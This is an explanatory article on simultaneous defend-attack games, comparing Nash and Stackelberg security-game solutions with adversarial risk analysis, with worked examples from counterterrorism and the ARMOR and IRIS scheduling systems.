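# Simultaneous defend-attack games: security games and adversarial risk analysis

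## The defender's problem when attacks are chosen by an opponent

A simultaneous defend-attack game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which a defender chooses a protection and an attacker chooses an attack, neither knowing the other's choice. Analysts use these games to work out how to spend limited resources against deliberate threats such as terrorism and cyberattacks. They solve them in two main ways. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on one another, looks for an equilibrium, which is a pair of plans where neither side would gain by changing only its own. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) advises only the defender. The analyst forecasts the attack by modelling the attacker's decision as the defender sees it, then recommends the defence with the best average result against that forecast.

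### The elements of the game

A standard example comes from *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua, 2012). An aviation authority decides whether to put marshals on passenger flights, while a terrorist group decides whether to try to hijack one. The marshals travel undercover and the group plans in secret, so each side has to base its choice on a guess about the other's.

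That lack of information makes the game simultaneous. If the authority fixes its policy in January and the group makes its plan in June, the game is still simultaneous as long as the policy does not leak. The literature calls the defender "she" and the attacker "he". In a sequential defend-attack game, he sees the defence, such as a wall or a scanner at the gate, before he chooses. A visible defence can therefore deter him or send him elsewhere, while a hidden one can influence him only through what he expects her to have done.

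The defender chooses a defence d, the attacker chooses an attack a, and the outcome is s. In the example, d is either marshals or no marshals, a is either a hijacking attempt or none, and s is 1 if a hijacking succeeds and 0 if it does not. Each side has a utility, a number that measures how good a result is for that side. The defender's utility is u_D(d, s) and the attacker's is u_A(a, s). The defender's depends on d as well as s because marshals cost money, and the attacker's depends on a as well as s because an attempt uses up people and materials even when it fails. More general versions let both utilities depend on d, a and s.

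Each side also has its own probabilities for the outcome, p_D(s | d, a) and p_A(s | d, a), where the bar means "given". The two sets are separate because the sides know different things. The authority knows how good its marshals are, and the group knows whom it would send.

From these ingredients the analyst computes an expected utility for every pair of choices, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. For the defender it is

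ψ_D(d, a) = p_D(0 | d, a) · u_D(d, 0) + p_D(1 | d, a) · u_D(d, 1)

and the attacker's, ψ_A(d, a), has the same form with his own utilities and probabilities. In the example the authority gives an attempt a 0.1 chance of success with marshals aboard and 0.8 without them, so marshals are much the better choice if the group tries a hijacking. If it does not, they are only a cost. Her decision therefore turns on how likely the attempt is, a quantity that appears in neither her utilities nor her outcome probabilities. Call it π_D(a), her probability that he chooses attack a. The value of a defence is then the sum of π_D(a) · ψ_D(d, a) over all the attacks. In a sequential game she needs p_D(a | d) instead, a separate forecast for each defence he might see.

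A bi-agent influence diagram shows the whole structure in one picture. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) draw decisions as squares, uncertain events as circles and utilities as hexagons. Nodes that concern only the defender are white, those that concern only the attacker are grey, and those that concern both are striped. The diagram for the marshals case has five nodes.

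| Node | Appearance | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals or none (d) | White square | None |
| Hijack or not (a) | Grey square | None |
| Outcome (s) | Striped circle | From d and from a |
| Defender's utility | White hexagon | From d and from s |
| Attacker's utility | Grey hexagon | From a and from s |

An arrow into a circle or a hexagon represents influence, such as the marshals' effect on the chance that a hijacking succeeds. An arrow into a square means that whoever makes that decision already knows the value at the arrow's tail. No arrow joins the two squares here, which shows that the game is simultaneous. If the group had an informant in the marshals' scheduling office, the analyst would draw an arrow from d to a, and the game would become sequential.

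### Why fixed attack probabilities mislead

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the standard method for rare disasters, suits hazards that don't respond to the defender's choices, such as earthquakes and broken valves. An earthquake is as likely after a city reinforces its bridges as before. PRA also seems to offer a simpler way to get π_D(a), but an attacker can respond to defences. The method took shape in studies of nuclear reactor safety in the 1970s. The analyst splits an accident into steps, assigns a probability to each possible result of a step, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and weights the damage at the end of the path by the product. The diagram of these paths is called an event tree.

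The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the method to terrorism in its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, carried out by the research contractor Battelle Memorial Institute. The assessment ranked 28 pathogens and other biological agents by expected deaths. Its event tree had 17 stages, from how often a group starts an attack, through its choice among eight types of target and the 28 agents, to detection of the release. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

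A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the assessment at the department's request and reported in 2008. In its chapter on the model, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the committee objected that the experts had to predict at the outset how the adversary would behave. It argued that for decisions this complex, the analysis should produce the probabilities of the adversary's actions instead of taking them as inputs. As a thought experiment, it supposed that a discovery completely changed the estimate of how much harm one biological agent could do. All the probabilities in the tree would stay the same, including the probability that terrorists choose that agent and the probability that the government prepares against it. The probabilities also stay fixed when terrorists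 can watch American defences and adapt.

Five members of the committee restated the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look negligible. This analogy is weaker than the thought experiment. PRA adds up the risk over all paths, so dividing one threat into many unlikely paths does not shrink the total. The total comes out too low only if the experts underrate the whole family of attacks, and any method that relies on their judgment could have the same fault. The thought experiment exposes a fault in the tree itself, because an attacker who learns that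 one of his options has become more destructive has a reason to favour it.

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the same National Academies report, proposed three kinds of model to replace the fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices. The first is a decision tree in which the terrorist always picks the branch that does the most damage. In the second, a three-stage optimisation, the government invests in defences too large to hide, the attacker observes them and strikes where expected damage is greatest, and the government uses what it has bought to limit the harm. The third is game theory. The committee acknowledged that assuming such a capable attacker gives a conservative estimate of the risk.

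DHS disputed the committee's criticism as well as its proposed remedy. DHS (2008) said in reply to a draft of the report that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed the terrorists' aims and reasoning, so the probabilities already accounted for an intelligent adversary. DHS also said that one committee member had conceded in a meeting that this was possible. The committee saw no evidence that the analysts had analysed the whole decision in the depth required. Even if DHS was right, the probabilities apply only to the defences the analysts had in mind. They cannot show what an attacker would do after a change of defence, which a government needs to know when choosing between defences.

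DHS's complaint about the alternatives is stronger. A model in which terrorists always find the most damaging plan assumes they know things the government still did not know after a decade of modelling consequences. DHS argued that such a model should use the consequences the terrorists perceive. In the notation of the marshals case, a worst-case model gives the attacker the defender's probabilities p_D and the opposite of her utility u_D. DHS was in effect asking for the attacker's own beliefs p_A and values u_A.

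Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt made the general case for event trees in a technical note that DHS (2008) attached to its reply. They granted that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part of a terrorism assessment, but argued that relative judgments are easier. Many people who could not estimate the probability of a radiological attack would still call it more likely than a nuclear one. An analyst can assess probabilities given current defences and intelligence, then reassess them whenever a new defence is added. Since every probability depends on what the assessor knows, they saw no fundamental difference here between terrorism and natural hazards. They also reported that five of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism, while the other two had reservations and wanted other methods added alongside them. The poll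 is weak evidence for the 2006 assessment, because the respondents judged the method in general and did not necessarily know how DHS had applied it.

In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues published the argument at greater length in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Gerald Brown, who had sat on the National Academies committee, and Cox replied in the same journal with *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), which disputed the claim that terrorism and natural hazards involve the same kind of conditioning. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work. He chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because he learned it. An attacker who is unsure what will work might instead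 choose whatever the defender's experts think most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even one drawn at random.

Those examples depend on the attacker having seen the estimates, but another of their examples does not. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, and both sides agree that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. On present information, B is the attacker's better choice, so a defender using a conventional analysis predicts B and guards against it.

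Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 0.6 probability that he learns it would and uses it; otherwise he falls back on A. Guarding against B alone saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while guarding lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The better defence changes from guarding against B alone to guarding lightly against both, because the attacker will know whether B would work and the defender will not. If the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly, he would still choose B whatever he found, and guarding against B alone would remain correct.

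Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In an example from Brown and Cox, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so the defender strengthens her protection against A. The attacker knows that elite teams carried out nearly all the A attacks and ordinary members nearly all the B attacks. Elite teams succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary members succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If the added protection pushes either group from A to B, that group's success rate roughly doubles.

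All these figures are invented, so they show that fixed probabilities can go wrong but not how often. The two-plan example also fits poorly with the remedy Brown and Cox prefer. They recommend that a defender who cannot tell what the attacker will learn should list every set of attack probabilities consistent with her knowledge and choose the defence whose worst case is least bad. But the 576,000 rests on a single forecast, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, which they derive by asking what the attacker would learn and what he would then do. A defender who can describe the attacker's decision even roughly can make such a forecast.

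Ezell and von Winterfeldt agree that new defences call for new probabilities, so the remaining dispute is over how to revise them. With an event tree, experts must revise them by judgment for each defence under consideration, and the committee counted 5,448 distinct probabilities for each agent in the 2006 tree. With a model of the attacker's decision, the analyst changes the defence that the attacker sees, or expects in a simultaneous game, and recomputes the attacker's best attack. Event trees are still useful for mapping what could happen. A later committee judged, in the National Academies' *Security Risk Assessment* (2016), that analysts can use them to explore attack scenarios against nuclear plants.

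### Where adversarial risk analysis came from

The idea of forecasting an opponent's behaviour and optimising against the forecast predates the dispute over bioterrorism. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a 2009 talk that shares its title with the later paper, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks trace the idea to two sources from 1982. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player should treat an opponent's move as a Bayesian statistician treats any unknown, by assigning probabilities to it and maximising expected utility. Howard Raiffa, writing on negotiation, proposed advising one party using a description of how the others are likely to behave. The game theorist John Harsanyi objected that this leaves open where the probabilities come from.

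Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema partly addressed this problem in 2002 by modelling the terrorists' decision from the defender's side. They used single best estimates of the terrorists' probabilities and utilities, and made each attack's probability proportional to its expected utility for the terrorists. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected utility would always take his best option, rather than choose among attacks in proportion to their expected utility. In their view, the defender is unsure what the attacker will do because she is unsure of his utilities and probabilities, and her forecast should express that uncertainty.

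Rios Insua, Rios and Banks named the approach in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009) and developed it mainly using auctions. David Banks had served on the committee that criticised the 2006 assessment. The 2012 paper applied the method to counterterrorism, and Banks, Rios and Rios Insua published a book on it in 2015.

ARA splits the influence diagram of the marshals case into two. In the defender's diagram, it replaces the grey square for the hijacking with a circle, because the attack is uncertain to her, and removes the attacker's hexagon. The second diagram shows the attacker's problem as she imagines it, with his decision as a square and her choice of marshals as a circle. She solves the second diagram to obtain π_D(a), which she then uses in the first. Game theorists keep both squares in a single diagram and solve for the two choices together. The basic version of this approach requires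 each side to know the other's utilities and probabilities.

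## Solving the game by equilibrium

The equilibrium that game theorists usually look for in a simultaneous game takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. In terms of the two sides' expected utilities, a pair of choices (d*, a*) is a Nash equilibrium if

ψ_D(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_D(d, a*) for every defence d

ψ_A(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_A(d*, a) for every attack a

Neither side sees the other's choice before acting, so each must work out the other's equilibrium strategy to find its own. Each side must therefore know the other's utilities and probabilities and be confident that the other is reasoning from the same information. This is the common knowledge assumption, which proponents of ARA consider unrealistic in security.

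### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, worth 3 and 1, and the attacker strikes one of them. If the guard is there, he gains nothing. If not, he gains the target's value and she loses the same amount. Game theorists call a game like this, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, zero-sum. The defender's losses are:

| | He strikes target 1 | He strikes target 2 |
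|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at target 2 | 3 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the guard always stood at target 1, the attacker would strike target 2. The defender would then want the guard at target 2, the attacker would switch to target 1, and so on. An equilibrium exists once each side can use a mixed strategy, a random choice with fixed probabilities.

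The guard stands at target 1 with probability c. The attacker expects 3(1 − c) from striking target 1 and c from striking target 2, and he chooses the larger. The defender minimizes the larger value by making the two equal. Solving 3(1 − c) = c gives c = 0.75, and either strike is then worth 0.75 to him. With any other c, she expects to lose more against an attacker who responds to it. With c = 0.5 he strikes target 1 and expects 1.5, and with c = 1 he strikes target 2 and gains 1.

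Suppose the attacker strikes target 1 with probability q. The defender expects to lose 1 − q if the guard is at target 1 and 3q if the guard is at target 2. Both losses equal 0.75 when q = 0.25. At these probabilities, neither side can gain by changing only its own plan.

The attacker aims three quarters of his strikes at target 2, although it is worth a third as much as target 1. The guard is usually at target 1, so a strike there succeeds one time in four, while a strike on target 2 succeeds three times in four. His expected gain is therefore the same at either target, and the exact figure of 0.25 comes from the defender's payoffs. A guard in the right place saves her 3 at target 1 and 1 at target 2, so if he struck target 1 more than a quarter of the time, she would keep the guard there permanently. At q = 0.5, for example, that would cut his average gain to 0.5.

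The equilibrium therefore gives an attack forecast, π_D(target 1) = 0.25, without any evidence about this particular attacker. The forecast alone does not tell the defender where to put the guard, since her expected loss is 0.75 either way. She uses c = 0.75 because it leaves the attacker nothing to exploit. If she saw three past strikes on target 2 for every one on target 1 and moved the guard to target 2 permanently, the attacker would soon switch to target 1, and she would lose 3 per attack.

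### Private information and commitment

Terrorists and governments hide their values and capabilities from each other. John Harsanyi dealt with this by giving each side a type, written τ_D or τ_A, which fixes its utilities and outcome probabilities. Each side knows its own type but not the other's. Both start from the same probabilities over pairs of types, the common prior π(τ_D, τ_A), and each knows that the other does. A strategy becomes a function that gives a choice for every type the player might be. In the notation of Banks and colleagues, two such functions d* and a* form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if

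ψ_D(d*(τ_D), a*, τ_D) ≥ ψ_D(d, a*, τ_D) for every type τ_D and every defence d

ψ_A(d*, a*(τ_A), τ_A) ≥ ψ_A(d*, a, τ_A) for every type τ_A and every attack a

Here ψ_D averages over the outcomes and over the attacker's possible types, which have probabilities π(τ_A | τ_D). Likewise, ψ_A averages over the outcomes and the defender's possible types.

Suppose the two-target game has a second type of attacker, who gains 1 from target 2 and nothing from target 1, and his probability under the common prior is 0.5. He always strikes target 2. The original type now strikes target 1 half the time, so the overall probability of a strike there is still 0.25 and the guard still covers it with probability 0.75. If the second type's probability were 0.8, the probability of a strike on target 1 would be at most 0.2, and the guard would stay at target 2. So to choose his plan, the original attacker needs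 to know what probability the defender gives the second type.

Another solution suits cases where the attacker can watch the defender for weeks before acting. In a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The defender announces or reveals a mixed strategy C, and the attacker observes its probabilities, though not where the guard will be on the day. Write g(C) for his response. The pair (C*, g) is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if

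ψ_A(C, g(C)) ≥ ψ_A(C, a) for every plan C and every attack a

ψ_D(C*, g(C*)) ≥ ψ_D(C, g(C)) for every plan C

and if, whenever several attacks are equally good for him, g(C) is the one that is best for her. This last condition about ties makes the equilibrium "strong".

The ability to commit can greatly increase a player's payoff. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues give a small example in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011). In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

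| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the row player chooses Top, which gives her 1 more than Bottom whatever the column player does. He expects this and chooses Left, so she gets 1. If she can commit to tossing a fair coin between Top and Bottom, Left and Right each give him an average of 0.5. He breaks the tie in her favour by choosing Right, and she averages 2.5. She can avoid relying on this tie-break by playing Top with probability 0.49, which makes Right strictly better for him and still gives her an average of 2.49.

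A defender who commits never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, since she could always commit to her Nash strategy. Stackelberg equilibrium also requires less knowledge. The defender must know the attacker's payoffs, but he needs to know only her plan, which he can learn by surveillance. In a Nash equilibrium he must know her payoffs too. Korzhyk and colleagues consider that assumption much harder to justify in practice and suggest it may be why deployed systems rely on Stackelberg equilibrium.

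### The security game

Most of this work uses the model that Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) set out in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*. The attacker chooses one target from a list, such as airport terminals or flights. The defender has a limited number of resources, such as dog teams or marshals, and a target is covered if at least one of them is there. Each target has four payoffs. In one illustration, the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets −10 if the attacker strikes the target while it is covered, and they get −20 and 30 if it is uncovered. The payoffs need not sum to zero, because a captured attacker may still value the publicity.

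The model's main simplification is that payoffs depend only on which target he strikes and whether she has covered it. Nothing changes if she was also guarding somewhere else. Her plan therefore reduces to a coverage probability c_t for each target, and her expected utility from a strike on t is

ψ_D(c, t) = c_t · U_D^c(t) + (1 − c_t) · U_D^u(t)

where U_D^c(t) and U_D^u(t) are her covered and uncovered payoffs. The attacker's expected utility has the same form. With the illustrative payoffs he expects 30 − 40c_t, so coverage above 0.75 makes the target a losing prospect for him.

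This reduction makes large problems solvable. Ten resources can cover 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. Earlier algorithms had to list every assignment, while the new ones handle only 100 probabilities, one per target. The model represents restrictions on real resources as schedules, which are sets of targets that one resource covers together. For example, an air marshal who flies out must fly back, so he covers a pair of flights. If one marshal's only legal schedules are flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, no plan can cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered.

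The Stackelberg game fits a police force whose checkpoints anyone can watch. It fits undercover marshals less well, because an attacker may be unable to learn how often they fly on a given route. If he acts without that knowledge, the game is simultaneous, and the Nash and Stackelberg plans can differ, as in the coin-toss example. Korzhyk and colleagues asked what a defender should do if she does not know whether the attacker can observe her.

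They first proved that in a security game with one attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her minimax strategies, the plans that minimise the attacker's best expected payoff. The proof compares the game with a zero-sum version in which her payoffs are the negatives of his. Let Δ_D(t) be the amount by which covering target t raises her payoff if he strikes it, and Δ_A(t) the amount by which it lowers his. If he strikes target t with probability a_t, changing coverage from c′ to c raises her expected payoff by the sum over targets of a_t · (c_t − c′_t) · Δ_D(t). In the zero-sum version, Δ_A(t) replaces Δ_D(t). If his strike probabilities in that version are proportional to a_t · Δ_D(t) / Δ_A(t), every change of plan affects her expected payoff as it did before, up to a constant factor, so the same plans are best for her. His payoffs are the same in both games, and the rescaling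 leaves him striking the same targets, so he is still responding optimally. Every equilibrium of one game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the other with the same defender strategy. In zero-sum games, Nash and minimax strategies coincide by a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

As a result, the defender's equilibrium plan depends only on the attacker's payoffs. Suppose that in the two-target game she loses 3 whichever target falls, while he still values them at 3 and 1. Her Nash strategy is still to cover target 1 with probability 0.75, although she now cares equally about both. He now strikes each target half the time, because that makes her indifferent between covering one and the other, and her expected loss rises to 1.5. An analyst computing a defence this way must therefore get the attacker's values right, but can misjudge the defender's own values without changing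 the plan.

They also proved that the equilibria are interchangeable. If a game has several, she can play her part of one while he plays his part of another, and the result is still an equilibrium. Zero-sum games are known to have this property, and the rescaling carries it over to security games. This removes a standard difficulty with Nash equilibrium, that the two sides may pick different equilibria and both do badly. His expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but hers can vary. In one of the paper's examples, the same plan gives her 1 in one equilibrium and 2/3 in another, depending on which of his equally good strategies he uses.

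For practitioners, the most useful result is that every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if any subset of a schedule is itself a schedule, meaning that a resource able to cover several targets can also cover only some of them. Suppose a Stackelberg plan C gave the attacker more than his minimax payoff. The tempting targets are those that give him his best payoff under C. A minimax plan covers all of them more heavily than C does. Starting from the minimax plan, the defender can remove a little coverage from the tempting targets until each is worth slightly more to the attacker than any target outside this group. She can remove coverage from only these targets because she is free to drop targets from schedules. The attacker still strikes a tempting target, but all of them have more coverage than under C, so the defender does better than under C. This contradicts the assumption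 that C was her best commitment.

A defender in such a game can commit to the Stackelberg plan without knowing whether the attacker will observe it. The plan is her best commitment if he does, and it is still an equilibrium strategy if he does not. When every resource can cover any single target, as with checkpoints and dog teams, she usually has only one such plan. For each target t that he might strike, the plan's coverage probability is (U_A^u(t) − E*) / (U_A^u(t) − U_A^c(t)), where U_A^u(t) and U_A^c(t) are his uncovered and covered payoffs and E* is his minimax payoff. In the two-target game E* is 0.75, and the formula gives (3 − 0.75)/3 = 0.75 and (1 − 0.75)/1 = 0.25, as before.

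### Where the two solutions separate

Korzhyk and colleagues show that the result fails without the condition on schedules. In the counterexample, one resource can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the payoffs are as follows.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered | 10 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Defender, uncovered | 9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, covered | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
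| Attacker, uncovered | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The defender would much rather the attacker strike target 1 than target 2. If she covers the first pair with probability x, he expects 5 − 3x from target 1 and 4 − x from target 2, so he prefers target 1 when x is below 0.5. Her best commitment is x = 0.5, which gives her 9.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. In a simultaneous game she cannot influence his choice this way. He never strikes targets 3 or 4, so she always covers the first pair. He then strikes target 2, and she gets −2.

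Covering target 2 more heavily would steer the attacker towards target 1, but the schedule makes the defender cover target 1 at the same time, which steers him back. If the resource could leave target 1 uncovered a third of the time while always covering target 2, both targets would be worth 3 to him, and a strike on target 1 would give her about 9.67. That plan is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy. For air marshals, leaving a target uncovered would mean flying one leg as ordinary passengers and not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that they would not intervene.

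Suppose an attacker who cannot see the defender's plan strikes target 2 whatever she does. The even split then gives her −2.5, compared with −2 from full coverage of the first pair. If he can see the plan, the split gives her 11.5 more than full coverage, so even a 5% chance that he can see it is enough to favour the split. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a larger game in which the attacker observes the plan with some probability p_obs and the defender does not know whether he has. If a Stackelberg plan is also a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium plan of this larger game for every value of p_obs. Otherwise the equilibrium plan depends on p_obs, and they give no efficient way to compute it for large problems.

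To estimate how common the exceptions are, they generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many combinations of settings, with whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. In each game they computed a Stackelberg strategy and checked whether it was part of any Nash equilibrium. When each schedule covered two or three targets and the attacker made a single attack, the check failed in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. They find this encouraging for air marshals, who mostly fly pairs of flights chosen from a great many. However, real schedules and payoffs are not random; for instance, flights to the same region have similar payoffs. The experiment also did not measure how much the defender loses when the two strategies differ.

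The agreement fails much more often when the attacker can strike several targets at once. The payoffs from the separate strikes are assumed to add up, which *Additive Security Games* (2022) describes as a common assumption in the field. One example from Korzhyk and colleagues has three targets, one guard and two simultaneous strikes. The defender loses 11 from a strike on target 1 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered, so guarding it hardly limits the damage. A strike on target 2 or 3 loses the defender 3 if the target is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. The attacker gains 3 from striking target 1 uncovered and 1 from striking it covered, and 2 and 0 respectively at each of the others.

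If he observes her plan, she covers target 1 with probability 2/3 only to make it unattractive. He strikes the other two, and she expects to lose 5. If he does not observe it, covering target 1 does not deter him and saves only 1, so in the unique Nash equilibrium she leaves it open and divides the guard between targets 2 and 3. He strikes target 1 for certain, and she expects to lose 12.5. In the random games with two or three simultaneous strikes, the Stackelberg strategy was often not a Nash strategy across a wide range of settings. So for coordinated attacks, such as several hijackings on one morning, a defender does need to judge whether the attacker can see her plan.

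*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) shows that minimax, Stackelberg and Nash strategies are equally hard to compute across a wide class of security games, so computing time is not a reason to choose one over another. It also cautions that strong Stackelberg equilibrium may be the wrong concept when the players move simultaneously.

The rule about ties causes trouble even when the attacker observes the plan. In the version of the two-target game where the defender loses 3 at either target, her Stackelberg plan covers target 1 with probability 0.75, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets. She loses 0.75 on average if he strikes target 1 and 2.25 if he strikes target 2. The standard remedy is to reduce coverage of target 1 slightly so that he strictly prefers it. With coverage of 0.74, target 1 is worth 0.78 to him and target 2 is worth 0.74. But if he misjudges the difference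 by 0.04 and strikes target 2, she loses 2.22 on average. If she covers target 1 with probability 0.6, it is worth twice as much to him as target 2, but her expected loss rises to 1.2.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this weakness is typical. For almost all payoffs, a game has one best commitment, which is either a fixed choice or a mixture that leaves the attacker another best response that is worse for the defender. Among the plans to which the attacker has the same best response, the defender's expected utility changes linearly, so her best plan is at a corner of that set. If that corner is a mixture, it lies on the border where another response becomes equally good for the attacker. Payoffs in a security game repeat across many assignments, so the "almost all payoffs" result does not automatically cover them, but the two-target game has the same weakness.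 Zero-sum games are exempt because any two responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. Bulinski and colleagues add that scheduling constraints can make it impossible to move slightly away from the tie.

### ARMOR and IRIS

Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built the best-known systems that use these methods. Since August 2007, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) has scheduled police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals. The Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) on a limited scale in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights.

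Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, describe both. The airport police and other experts supply the payoffs, which depend on factors such as the damage an attacker could do by using a given road and the chance that a checkpoint there would stop him. ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, for example a 20% chance of a well-funded group and an 80% chance of an amateur. The software computes the coverage probabilities, then draws a schedule at random from them. Officers can require or forbid a particular checkpoint, but in practice they have not changed the schedules.

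The air marshals' problem is far larger, with 2,571 flights to a single region in one week. Entering four payoffs for each flight would have required 10,284 numbers. IRIS instead computes the payoffs from the values of flight attributes, which took 114 entries. It produced a schedule for that week in under 15 minutes. Although marshals fly undercover, the designers used a Stackelberg game because the service worries about surveillance and insiders. If the attacker in fact sees nothing, the justification for the schedules is the experimental finding that Stackelberg strategies are usually also Nash strategies.

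Nobody can run a controlled trial against terrorists, so Jain and colleagues collected indirect evidence. Police found 30 drug offences at the airport's checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. Jain and colleagues note that the number of checkpoints varied over the period. The people carrying drugs were also not the attackers whose payoffs the experts had estimated. A senior airport police officer told a congressional committee in 2008 that the airport had become safer, in part because of ARMOR. The air marshal service evaluated IRIS internally and adopted it for a pilot, but did not release the evaluation. Both agencies clearly found the software useful, but that is weaker than evidence that it deters or stops attacks.

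In simulations using the airport's payoffs, three dog teams on game-theoretic schedules gave the defender an average score of 1.11 over four games, while six teams sent to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. For the air marshals, equal probabilities achieved 81% of the optimum in the largest test. But the simulated attacker chose his best response and broke ties in the defender's favour, as the optimisation assumed, so the optimised schedule could not have lost. If the payoffs are right, the size of the gap still shows how much a defender loses by ignoring differences between targets. In another simulation, an attacker who could recognise simple patterns exploited the schedules the police had drawn up themselves, which never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running.

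Tambe's group tested the assumption that the attacker responds perfectly by having volunteers choose targets after limited observation of the guards. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the most successful plan allowed for anchoring bias, the tendency to hold on to a first guess about the guards' probabilities. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports a field trial of TRUSTS, which schedules ticket inspections on public transport. Its developers described the trial as the largest field evaluation of security games. The TRUSTS schedules did significantly better than competing ones, even though the competitors could draw on real-time knowledge, and models of attackers with limited rationality improved the results further. Inspectors meet fare dodgers every day and can learn how they behave, whereas Tambe's team found little usable data on past attacks at airports and ports, according to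 Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016).

Recent work extends the Stackelberg approach to new problems. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) uses a sequential version, and *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using security games to allocate scarce oversight of AI systems. Other papers change the assumptions about the players. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) considers players who care about the risk of bad outcomes as well as the average. In *Beyond Best Response* (2026), the defender plans her deceptions against an attacker who is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best, in case she has misjudged him.

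## Forecasting the attack from the attacker's own decision problem

Solving for an equilibrium gives the defence and the attack forecast together, whereas in ARA the defender makes the forecast first. Most of the work in ARA is therefore turning what the defender knows about the attacker into that forecast, π_D(a).

### From his decision to her forecast

Once she has a forecast, the defender faces an ordinary problem in decision analysis:

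d* = the defence d that maximises Σ_a π_D(a) · ψ_D(d, a)

The defender can state the utilities in ψ_D herself and get its outcome probabilities from conventional risk analysis. Banks and colleagues regard π_D(a) as harder to obtain than either. She could estimate it directly from experience. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) mention this option in *Insider threat modeling*, which applies ARA to employees who attack their own organisation. Alternatively, she could derive it from the decision the attacker faces.

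Suppose that he too maximises expected utility. His problem then mirrors hers:

a* = the attack a that maximises Σ_d π_A(d) · [Σ_s u_A(a, s) · p_A(s | d, a)]

Here π_A(d) is his probability that she has chosen defence d, which he needs because he cannot see her choice. If she knew u_A, p_A and π_A, she could compute a* and predict the attack with certainty. Since she does not, she replaces each unknown with a distribution over the values it might have, written with a capital letter: U_A for his utilities, P_A for his outcome probabilities and Π_A for his beliefs about her choice. Because the inputs are now random, so is the best attack:

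A* = the attack a that maximises Σ_d Π_A(d) · [Σ_s U_A(a, s) · P_A(s | d, a)]

π_D(a) = Pr(A* = a)

These probabilities describe her uncertainty about him rather than randomness in his choice, so they would move towards 0 and 1 if she learned more.

Pr(A* = a) rarely has an exact formula, so analysts estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a random experiment many times and counting the results. Joshi and colleagues do this as follows.

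1. She draws one complete attacker from her distributions: a set of utilities, a set of outcome probabilities and a belief about her defence.
2. She computes the expected utility of every attack for that attacker and notes the best one.
3. She repeats this thousands of times.
4. Her forecast for each attack is the share of the draws in which it came out best.

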